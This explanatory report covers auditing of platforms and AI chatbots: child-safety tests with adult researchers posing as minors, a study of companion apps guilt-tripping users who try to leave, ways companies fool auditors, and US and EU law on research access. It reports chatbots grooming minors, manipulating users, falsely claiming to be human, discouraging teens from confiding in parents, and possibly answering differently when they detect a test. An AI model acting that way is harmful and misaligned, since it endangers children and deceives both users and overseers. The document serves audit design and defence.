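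ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) covers Character.AI, where users create chatbots with personalities for others to talk to. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and picked ten bots to suit each child's interests. They talked to each of the 50 bots for 15 minutes, then continued for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that had kept the conversation going. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

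That is one harmful reply every four and a half minutes. The report doesn't give the total number of replies, so the failure rate is unknown. The researchers also sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. Still, even if such replies are rare, it would be hard to explain away a bot playing a 21-year-old who persuades a 12-year-old that she is ready for sex.

Journalists have run smaller tests. A "60 Minutes" correspondent posed as a child on Character.AI, where a bot called "evil Dora" encouraged her to shoplift, according to Deseret News (2026). The Wall Street Journal's testers, some posing as 13- and 14-year-olds, steered Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations, according to Nerdschalk's *Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots Caught Having Sexual Conversations with Users*. These tests show that the behaviour was possible, but not how common it was.

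A chatbot can also pass a compliance audit because the rule is bad. In August 2025, it emerged that Meta's internal policies had allowed inappropriate conversations with minors, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025). An auditor checking Meta's chatbots against those policies would have counted such conversations as compliant.

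### Meta's tests of its rivals

Meta secretly ran the largest known test of this kind. In June 2026, WIRED revealed that hundreds of Meta contractors had created fake accounts for under-18s and tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI (summarized in The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*). One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026. A spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds each about suicide and self-harm and about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. In one prompt, a contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

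Meta called this responsible, industry-standard practice and said it doesn't use such tests to train its own models. Google said it hadn't approved the testing and that its own checks showed Gemini following its policies. Character.AI said the contractors had violated its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts and called the project a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

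The public learned how Meta ran the tests, but no failure rates from the project have come out. If the contractors sent the same prompts to all three chatbots, the data could be valuable for comparing them. But Meta competes with all three companies, so an outsider would want to see every prompt and reply before trusting its ranking of them.

### Why adult accounts matter

Of these tests of minors' accounts, only the TikTok audit is known to have included matching adult accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and ParentsTogether Action describe using only child personas. Those are enough to show that a chatbot would sexualize a 12-year-old, which is wrong however it treats adults, but testing whether a company's protections for teenagers work would require adult accounts for comparison.

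Suppose an auditor registers accounts at random as 13- or 30-year-olds, sends the same prompts from all of them, and hides the ages from the people labelling the replies. If the teenagers get harmful replies 53 per cent of the time and the adults 55 per cent, the registered age has almost no effect on the replies. If the adults get harmful replies 90 per cent of the time, the safeguards for teenagers prevent many of them, though not nearly enough. The company would need to fix different things in the two cases, even though the teenagers' rate is the same.

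The auditor should also vary whether the user mentions an age in the conversation. ParentsTogether Action's researchers registered the accounts as children's and also told each bot the child's age, so it's unclear whether the platform used the registered age.

### Counting manipulation

"Manipulation" is too vague a term to count, so *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) narrowed it to what a companion app does when the user tries to leave. The paper defines a message as manipulative if it appeals to a specific emotion such as guilt, comes after the user has clearly signalled an intention to leave, and is meant to override that intention. Examples include saying "You're leaving already?" and mentioning a selfie, then asking if the user wants to see it.

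An app can respond manipulatively to a goodbye only if users say one, so De Freitas and colleagues measured how often they do. Users said goodbye in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Users who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and they did so in more than half of the longest conversations. An app that responds manipulatively to farewells would therefore affect its most engaged users most often.

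The researchers then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. They included Flourish as a contrast because it is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and they expected it not to manipulate users. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, sent a randomly chosen farewell, and recorded the response. The apps responded to 37 per cent of the 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics.

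No human user was leaving in these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". That doesn't matter much here, since the apps' responses were real. A bigger limitation is that each conversation lasted only a few messages, while people may talk to a companion for months. The 37 per cent figure also applies only to this group of apps, not to companion apps in general, and sending more farewells wouldn't change that.

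The audit did not compare farewells with other messages. Companions are built to be emotional, and some might send a needy message after anything the user says. An auditor could test this by randomly sending either a farewell or an ordinary remark after the fourth exchange, then comparing how often emotional appeals follow each. A higher rate after farewells would show that the attempt to leave triggers appeals.

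Even then, an audit wouldn't show that a company intended the clingy goodbyes. Companion apps earn money from ads, subscriptions and purchases, so they gain from longer conversations. But a language model could also have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction, and on Character.AI the users write the personalities. Comparing these apps with Flourish can't settle the question, because Flourish differs from them in much more than its business model.

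ParentsTogether Action used a broader definition and logged 173 instances of "emotional manipulation and addiction", including bots that said they felt abandoned when the child was away. Some bots also insisted that they were human, including a dermatologist bot that told a 13-year-old it was "a real human person". Character.AI says every chat has a prominent disclaimer reminding users that a character isn't real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. A chat can contain both the disclaimer and a bot's claim to be human, and a synthetic account can't show which one a child believes.

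### Do the tactics work on people?

An audit can count how often a platform guilt-trips its users, but only an experiment with people can show whether this changes their behavior. De Freitas and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,300 American adults chatted with a simulated companion and received either a manipulative or an ordinary response when the conversation ended. The manipulative responses increased engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times.

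That figure is for the most effective condition, and it could reflect a small base. If people who got an ordinary goodbye sent 0.2 further messages on average, 14 times as many would be only 2.8. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In the last experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy. So the tactics could lose a company users in the long run, even if they lengthen individual conversations.

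Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the wording keeps people in a test chat longer. It is weaker evidence about someone who has confided in the same companion for a year, and the participants were all adults, so it doesn't measure the effect on a lonely 14-year-old. A company could run that experiment on its own users by varying how its companions respond to goodbyes, though doing it with children would raise ethical problems.

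### How prosecutors have used the tests

In December 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, about harmful and sycophantic chatbots (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). Most of the letter's examples of conversations with children come from ParentsTogether Action's test, in which adult researchers posed as children. The letter wrongly describes these as conversations that "parents have publicly reported". Unlike a parent's report, the test is evidence only that a child could be exposed to such conversations, not that a real child was.

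The attorneys general said that "dark patterns", including manipulating users to keep them on an app, might break state law. They also asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release without retaliation, and publish the results without company approval.

A month later, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The complaint alleges that the product "manipulates" users, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed in October, and Oregon joined them in November. OpenAI responded to the October suits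 by saying that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them.

The October suits and Florida's all rely on state consumer protection laws, which can turn a company's marketing claims into rules it has to obey. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) disputes OpenAI's assurance to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and cites the company's page on parental controls. But an auditor can't determine whether OpenAI broke such a rule until someone decides how many harmful answers, and to which questions, would make the safety claim misleading.

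Arizona's allegation is easier to test. Its lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy. An auditor could write a hundred prompts describing situations in which a teenager might confide in a parent, send them from accounts with different stated user ages, and count how often ChatGPT advises against it.

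Audits can also check whether a change in a company's behaviour lasts. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025 and later went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children in any sale of the business, because the company had adopted its restrictions voluntarily and a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). An auditor with a few accounts registered to 15-year-olds could check within a day of a sale whether the restrictions were still in place.

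## How can a platform distort an audit, and how can an auditor detect it?

Platforms suspend suspicious accounts, test new features and update their algorithms, and any of these can spoil an audit even if nobody at the company knows about the audit. A company that does know can give the auditor better answers than it gives its users. Random assignment protects against much of the ordinary interference but little against deliberate tailoring, because a company that recognises the audit can change whichever results it likes.

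### Interference that nobody intended

Platforms look for automated accounts because spammers use them, and they can catch an auditor's synthetic accounts in the same way. In the audits of feeds, X's verification was the main reason a quarter of the planned accounts never ran, and the 2024 election audit lost some runs because TikTok suspended accounts. Such losses always reduce an audit's statistical power, but they bias the comparison only if they depend on the signal.

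Identity checks often remove more accounts from one group than from another. If a platform demands proof of age more often from accounts with a stated age of 16 than from those with a stated age of 30, the younger group will lose more accounts. The auditor should then report how far the missing accounts could change the result, as with suspensions.

A platform's own product tests mostly add noise to an audit. With 100 accounts per group, their effects nearly average out, but with four per group, a single account enrolled in a product test can produce the entire difference between groups. A permutation test accounts for this noise because the platform chose its test accounts without regard to the auditor's random group assignments.

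A platform can also distort an audit by changing its algorithm during the study. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of polarization on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Running all groups at the same time keeps the comparison valid, but the result describes a version of the algorithm that may have existed for only a few weeks.

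An auditor can watch for changes to the platform by sending the same 100 prompts every day. If about 8 answers usually differ from one day to the next, and then 30 differ one Tuesday, the company has almost certainly changed something. The auditor can then analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

The best-documented case of a company managing what regulators see concerns Meta's Ad Library, a searchable public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported it on 31 December 2025 from internal company documents, in a story reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using the library to check how well Meta handled scam ads, many of which showed fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's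 identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue.

Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the staff went four days without finding any scam ads. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

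Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India. It built lists of keywords for each country to imitate the searches that regulators might run.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because the company also removes them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in a year.

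As Stone says, users could no longer see the deleted ads. But a search of the library measures scams on the platform only if the ads it finds are typical of the rest. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them, deleting those 500 cuts the regulators' count to zero but the true number by only 5 per cent. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what regulators search for, although the figure comes from Meta and users may report scams less when they expect no response.

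Regulators could have noticed the problem by keeping some search terms in reserve. If the terms they had used for months found no scams and new terms of the same kind found 40, the clean-up had tracked the terms they searched. Each new term is useful only for a while, and Meta was trying to guess them in advance. Meta also made its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new library search, so searching could itself change the results. An auditor should therefore save the first results of each search.

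An auditor can also bypass the library. In a separate story on the Pulitzer Prizes page, Horwitz describes how, in November 2025, he tested Meta's policies on get-rich-quick schemes by buying ads that offered a weekly return of 10 per cent. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people, and he told those who responded that he was a reporter. The test shows that Meta could miss an obvious scam, but not how often, because he bought only a few ads and placed them through agencies whose accounts had extra protection from automatic removal.

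No outside audit uncovered what Meta did in Japan. The deletions would have looked like ordinary enforcement from outside, and only the internal documents revealed their purpose.

### How few answers a company has to change

Meta deleted the ads for everybody. A company can instead change only the answers it gives the auditor. This is easiest when the company knows which queries are the auditor's, and regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance.

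Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers such a company would have to alter. Their auditor compares the rates at which two groups get a favourable answer, and fails the company if the gap is above a set threshold. The minimum number of altered answers, rounded up, is:

m = (true gap − threshold) × size of the smaller group

Altering one answer changes the rate of only one group, by 1 divided by the size of that group. Each altered answer can therefore change a rate by at most 1 divided by the size of the smaller group, and the company must alter enough answers to cover the excess.

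Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 200 men's applications and 200 women's, and allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between their acceptance rates. The model accepts 120 of the men (60 per cent) and 90 of the women (45 per cent), so the gap is 15 points. To pass, the company has to hide 10 points, which it can do by changing 20 of the women's rejections to acceptances (0.10 × 200 = 20). This raises the women's rate to 55 per cent. If the gap were only 1 point over the limit, the company would have to alter two answers.

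The company can hide a gap by altering fewer answers when the groups are unequal. With 360 men and 40 women, each woman's answer moves the gap by 2.5 points, so altering four would hide the 10-point excess. A larger audit doesn't solve the problem, because with equal groups the share of answers the company has to alter is half the excess, whether the auditor sends 400 queries or 40,000.

The formula is proven, and it applies to randomized audits as well as observational ones because it uses only the two rates. But the example of two altered answers overstates how fragile audits are. With 200 queries in each group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the audit couldn't reliably distinguish a 6-point gap from a 5-point one even if the company were honest. The 20 alterations that hide a 10-point excess are a more serious threat.

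### Canary queries

A canary query is an audit input whose true answer the auditor already knows. If the company's answer to it is different, the auditor has evidence of tampering. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one altered canary as:

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of queries in the audit set, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the company can't tell a canary from any other query. If q is 1, the answer to each canary has an m/n chance of being altered, so the chance that none of the k canary answers is altered is (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

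With 400 queries in two equal groups and q = 1, the formula gives:

| Excess gap hidden | Altered answers | 5 canaries | 20 canaries | 50 canaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 points | 20 | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20 points | 40 | 41% | 88% | 99% |

Canaries work well only against large deceptions. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching two altered answers out of 400, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of them. The canaries also need to look ordinary. If the company recognises half of them (q = 0.5), the chance of catching 40 alterations with 20 canaries falls from 88 to 64 per cent.

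The auditor can remove much of the advantage that unequal groups give the company by placing the same number of canaries in each group. To hide a 10-point excess within one group, the company must alter 10 per cent of that group's answers, however small the group is. In the audit with 360 men and 40 women, spreading 20 canaries in proportion would put only two among the women, giving a 19 per cent chance of detecting the four alterations. Putting ten in each group would raise that chance to about 65 per cent.

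A harder problem is deciding what counts as the "true" answer. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get canary answers from crowdworkers or from the company's public interface. Crowdworkers can provide the correct answers, but even a model that hasn't been tampered with gets some answers wrong. One model in the paper's experiments, which predicts credit card defaults, is right about 82 per cent of the time. With 20 canaries labelled by their correct answers, it would get at least one wrong 98 per cent of the time without any tampering. The formula therefore works only if the auditor knows which answers ordinary users get from the model.

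### Covert accounts and official access

To test directly whether a platform treats audit queries differently, an auditor can send the same queries through the official channel, which the company knows about, and through synthetic accounts that the company doesn't know are part of an audit. Every query then serves as a check for distortion. If the same query can't go through both channels, the auditor can assign each query to one of them at random. Being visibly part of an audit is then the signal, and the auditor can analyze its effect in the same way as the effect of a name or a stated age.

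A single unexplained mismatch is enough to raise suspicion if a system always gives the same answer to the same input, but a chatbot's answers can vary randomly, and the auditor has to allow for that. Suppose the hiring model changes its decision on 10 per cent of repeated queries, equally often in each direction. If the auditor sends the 200 women's applications through both channels, about 10 women will be accepted only through the official channel and about 10 only through the covert one. If the company turns 20 official rejections into acceptances, those numbers become roughly 28 and 8, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If it alters only two answers, they become about 12 and 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

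This comparison assumes that the company can't recognise the covert accounts and that both channels are supposed to give the same results. An official interface might run an older version of the model or leave out personalisation, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the company for an explanation but doesn't prove deceit. An AI model may also change its answers because it detects a test, even if nobody at the company planned this.

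Godinot and colleagues cite two studies of TikTok's interface for researchers as evidence that the data a platform shares can differ from what its users experience. They also cite a case in which errors in data that Facebook gave academics undermined published work. These cases show that official data can be wrong, but not that either company falsified it.

The other published remedies have less support. Each rests on theorems and the researchers' own simulations, and none of the papers includes a test on a live platform.

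### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor without covert access can still check whether the company's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that the auditor collect a private set of inputs with known correct answers, then check whether the gap between groups is acceptable and whether the error rate is no higher than a competent model's. A company that alters answers to close the gap will usually make some of them wrong, which raises its error rate.

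This check works only if the auditor's expectations are private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who uses a well-known public dataset therefore gets no protection from the check.

A company can distort an audit to some extent even when the dataset is private. Suppose the best available models get 18 per cent of cases wrong, so the auditor tolerates error rates up to 18 per cent. A company whose model gets 15 per cent wrong can make another 3 per cent of its answers wrong without exceeding that limit. If all of those answers belong to one of two equally sized groups, the gap between the groups moves by 6 percentage points. Some alterations will also happen to correct a mistake, which lowers the error rate and lets the company alter more answers.

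In simulations with photographs of celebrities and US census data, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on how many errors the auditor would accept. The researchers then based that limit on the accuracy of the best model they trained, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap that a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four settings they show, where the task was to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest company's model makes few errors and the auditor can set a low limit.

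Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also derived a formula for the probability of detection, assuming that every plausible model is equally likely. The probability is zero when the auditor's own labels show no gap between the groups. In that case, closing the gap in the company's answers never moves them further from the labels, so the manipulation doesn't look like an error.

The method works only where correct answers exist. Census records show whether a person has a job, but no dataset shows which applicants deserved an interview or which posts belonged in someone's feed. This check would be hard to apply to most of the systems that auditors have studied on live platforms.

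### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues instead stop the company from learning which answers the auditor will use. The company and the auditor first agree on a large candidate set of inputs. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random subset of the inputs as the audit set and collects only the answers to those inputs.

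A technique called private information retrieval keeps the company from finding out which answers the auditor collected. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the wanted answer and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this list without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. In the paper's timings, this took less than four seconds even for an eight-gigabyte table. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make the method easier for companies to accept.

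The researchers tested it on models they had trained to predict credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. They simulated a company that tries to hide half of its gap. Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. In the best case, which concerned race in the reoffending data, the chance with 50 canaries rose from 68 to 90 per cent. In the worst, where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the hate speech data, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

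Most of that doubling comes from an assumption about how the company behaves. In all seven settings, the reported number of alterations is about enough to remove the gap entirely, whereas the company in the ordinary audit removes only half of it. The theorem behind the method states how many alterations are enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't prove that a company needs that many.

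In the hiring example, suppose the candidate set has 2,000 applications, half of them from women, and the auditor secretly picks 400 at random. To reduce its gap from 15 points to the 5-point threshold, the company has to alter 100 answers. That is 5 per cent of the total, the same share as before, so 20 canaries still have a 64 per cent chance of detecting the alterations. But the company can no longer be sure of passing, because the gap in the auditor's sample will be above 5 points about half the time. To improve its odds, it has to alter more answers, which makes detection more likely. If it alters 150, enough to remove the gap completely, the chance of detection rises to 79 per cent.

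Even then, the company would fail about one audit in four by chance, as would an honest company with no gap. A sample of 400 is too small for a 5-point threshold, whether or not the sample is hidden.

The method also requires the company's cooperation, so it suits a regulator with legal powers better than an outside researcher. It checks only the answers in the candidate set, so a company could answer all 2,000 applications fairly and go on treating its real applicants as before. To catch that, the auditor would still need canary answers from the public service.

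### Scoring equivalent content alike

When a regulator uses software to measure how much harmful content a feed contains, the platform can lower the result without falsifying anything by showing a version of the same content that the software rates as less harmful. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the examples of a different caption, thumbnail or paraphrase. If the software gives a post a harm score of 0.95 and a reworded copy 0.15, a platform that switches to the copy improves its rating without protecting anyone.

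Their remedy groups content that means the same thing and gives every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the post then score 0.95, so switching between them gains nothing. Burnat and Davidson proved that this is the smallest correction that treats equivalent versions alike and never lowers a score.

The correction also yields a guarantee about the true amount of harmful content:

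harmful share ≤ (measured score ÷ lowest score of any harmful group) + labelling error

If the labels are correct, every harmful group scores at least 0.85, and the regulator allows an average score of up to 0.20, then at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 23.5 per cent of what the platform shows can be harmful. In a simulation with those numbers, a platform that maximized only engagement filled its feed with harmful content and still passed the uncorrected test. Under the corrected test, 7.4 per cent of its feed was harmful. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues of content, the harmful share averaged 100 per cent under the uncorrected test and 11.6 per cent under the corrected one.

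Burnat and Davidson built these catalogues so that every harmful item had a disguised version, and they make no claim about real platforms. The guarantee also depends on the kind of harmful content that the software scores lowest. If the software scores one kind at 0.05 or less however it is worded, the limit becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 400 per cent, which rules out nothing.

The groups also have to be correct. Even if reviewers agree on 95 per cent of the labels, a platform could fill its feed with items from the other 5 per cent. Burnat and Davidson therefore want a limit on the error for each item, not just on the average. The guarantee doesn't cover wordings that the platform invents after the regulator has published the groups, and on a real platform new wordings would appear every day.

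### Pooling auditors

Several auditors working together can send more varied queries than one could alone. Hospitals and employers, for example, hold realistic records that they can't share with each other. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, designed a system in which each auditor queries the model with its own records and shares only four numbers: the queries it sent and the positive answers it received for each of two groups. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' positive-answer rates as one auditor with all the records would find.

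Averaging the auditors' separate results can give a different answer from pooling their counts. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 men and 9 of 10 women at one employer, and 2 of 10 men and 30 of 100 women at another. Women do 10 points better at each employer, but in the pooled counts men do 39 points better (82 of 110 against 39 of 110). Biswas and colleagues treat the pooled gap as correct because they want the difference across the whole population. That gap doesn't measure the effect of gender on the model's decisions, but a name-swap test would.

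When auditors share only counts, nobody can check whether their numbers are real. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, adding two dishonest ones working for the company was enough to make a 23-point gap look acceptable. Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence because an honest hospital with unusual patients would also stand out.

Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor's reports with its own earlier ones. The audit runs in rounds of 300 queries per auditor. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same records, so its rates should stay about the same, while an auditor trying to cancel out everyone else's results has to keep adjusting its own. Each new report gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)², where S is the number of standard deviations between it and that auditor's history, capped at 8. A report one standard deviation off gets a weight of 1/4, and one eight or more off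 gets 1/81.

A simulation of the system used two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama classified people's occupations from short biographies, dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass in 97 per cent of audits without the defence and 3 per cent with it. The failures all came from the model closest to the threshold, which had a gap of 6.3 points against a limit of 5. When 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest, that model passed 20 per cent of the time. The defence works by detecting inconsistency, so it is weaker against an auditor who reports the same false rates from the start.

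The system protects honest auditors from dishonest ones, but it assumes that the company answers audit queries the same way it answers everyone else's. A company may find it harder to recognise audit queries that use real records from many organisations than a batch from one regulator, but Biswas and colleagues did not test whether a company could recognise them.

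## What does the law forbid auditors to do, and what access does it guarantee?

Auditors can be confident of getting the same answers as ordinary users only if the platform doesn't recognise the audit. This usually requires synthetic accounts, which most platforms forbid in their terms of service. American researchers spent five years in court trying to establish whether breaking those terms is a crime. They got a favourable ruling, but it protects auditors from less than people often assume. The European Union gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms, but it is unclear whether that right covers experiments with synthetic accounts.

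### Is a fake account a crime in the United States?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984, is the main American law against hacking. It criminalizes obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access, and it lets companies sue violators. If authorization depends on a website's terms, anyone who breaks them by signing up under a false name could be committing a federal crime.

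In June 2016, four researchers, including Christian Sandvig, and a media organisation challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two of the researchers, the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to test whether hiring sites such as LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor discriminate by race or gender. They would post fictitious jobs, create fictitious job seekers and see how the sites ranked them. They acknowledged that this would break the sites' terms, but argued that prosecuting them for it would violate their freedom of speech.

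In March 2020, a federal judge in the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In his reading, people access a computer without authorization only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password that checks who they are. The plaintiffs, Wilson and Mislove, planned to log in to accounts they had created and pay any fees, so they would not bypass such a gate. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and rarely get read, so they don't give people fair warning of a crime. He added that enforcing them through criminal law would risk turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

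Since the research wasn't criminal, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the right to free speech protects such research. The ruling doesn't establish a right to audit, and other courts don't have to follow it because it came from a district court. The researchers' own lawyers, on the ACLU of DC's page *Sandvig v. Barr*, called it "just one judge's opinion" and pointed out that no court order stopped the government from prosecuting their clients.

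The judge noted that breaking a site's terms may have consequences under civil law. He didn't decide whether a company can withdraw someone's permission to use a public website by sending a cease-and-desist letter, or whether researchers may use false or borrowed business details to get through a site's checks. The second question matters to anyone who wants to pose as an employer, and an auditor who uploads a forged ID to pass an age check would face a similar uncertainty.

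The researchers appealed, then asked the appeals court to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database at an acquaintance's request, which his department's policy forbade. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database and using it for a forbidden purpose did not make his access unauthorized.

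The Supreme Court described access in terms of "gates" that are either up or down. Ohm explains in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that the Court did not decide what counts as a gate, and the majority left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers qualify or whether contracts and policies can too. The ACLU of DC treated the decision as confirmation of its victory and dropped the appeal, but it described the decision as covering violations of terms of service, which goes further than the footnote allows.

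Ohm, a law professor, nevertheless expects courts to impose liability under the Act rarely, if ever, for breaking terms of service alone. The majority had objected to a reading that would make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook, and few people would call a clause deep in unread small print a gate. But Ohm argues, against most other commentators, that a cease-and-desist letter should have the same legal force as a password, because the sender is telling a particular person to stay out.

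The Justice Department has also made prosecution less likely. In May 2022, it told prosecutors that breaking a website's terms is not enough to justify charges, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example. But the department can change that policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

### Bans, contracts and lawsuits

For most auditors, criminal charges are a smaller risk than losing their accounts, which the platform can close immediately without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with the help of volunteers. An auditor who depends on synthetic accounts can lose an entire experiment this way.

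A platform can also sue for breach of contract. The best-known example is LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn's public profiles. In 2022, an appeals court held that copying public pages probably didn't violate the CFAA. Later that year, a district judge found that hiQ had still breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through contractors who used fake accounts. The case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A university team that caused no measurable loss might owe far less in damages, but it would still have to pay for its defence.

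Platforms have used such claims against their critics. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later ran the ChatGPT tests with fictional 13-year-olds, over its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes X as the platform that has sued researchers most aggressively, and adds that Facebook threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. AlgorithmWatch shut down its study of Instagram soon afterwards, without a court ruling.

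Anti-circumvention law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. Typing ordinary questions into a chatbot bypasses no such measure, but defeating a block on automated access might. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions, but in October 2024 refused one for research into bias and other harms in generative AI. The US Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

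### A safe harbour for AI research

Auditors of chatbots face the same problems. Character.AI accused Meta's contractors of violating its terms by posing as teenagers. A university team that registered the same kind of accounts would presumably violate those terms too, since the rule doesn't depend on the tester's motive.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies' own access programmes are no substitute, because a company that chooses who may test its products can favour people it expects to be friendly.

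The technical promise is harder to keep in a black-box audit. A company can spare the auditor's accounts from suspension only if it knows which ones they are, and then it can also give them better answers than everyone else gets. A university could avoid this by keeping a sealed, dated list of the accounts. If the company suspended one, the university would show that the account was on the list and ask the company to restore it, which would reveal that account but not the others.

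These promises remain voluntary. The state attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 asked them not to retaliate against outside testers, but their letter doesn't create a legal defence. In late 2026, the United States still had no statute protecting good-faith AI research from contract claims or account bans. A researcher's protection therefore depends on which company's product they test.

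### What the Digital Services Act offers

The DSA places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces these duties. Its list includes services owned by Meta, Google, X, TikTok and LinkedIn (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these companies' data:

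| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Publicly accessible in the service's interface | Not public |
| Open since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | "Vetted" researchers at a research organisation |
| Who assesses applications | The platform | A national regulator |

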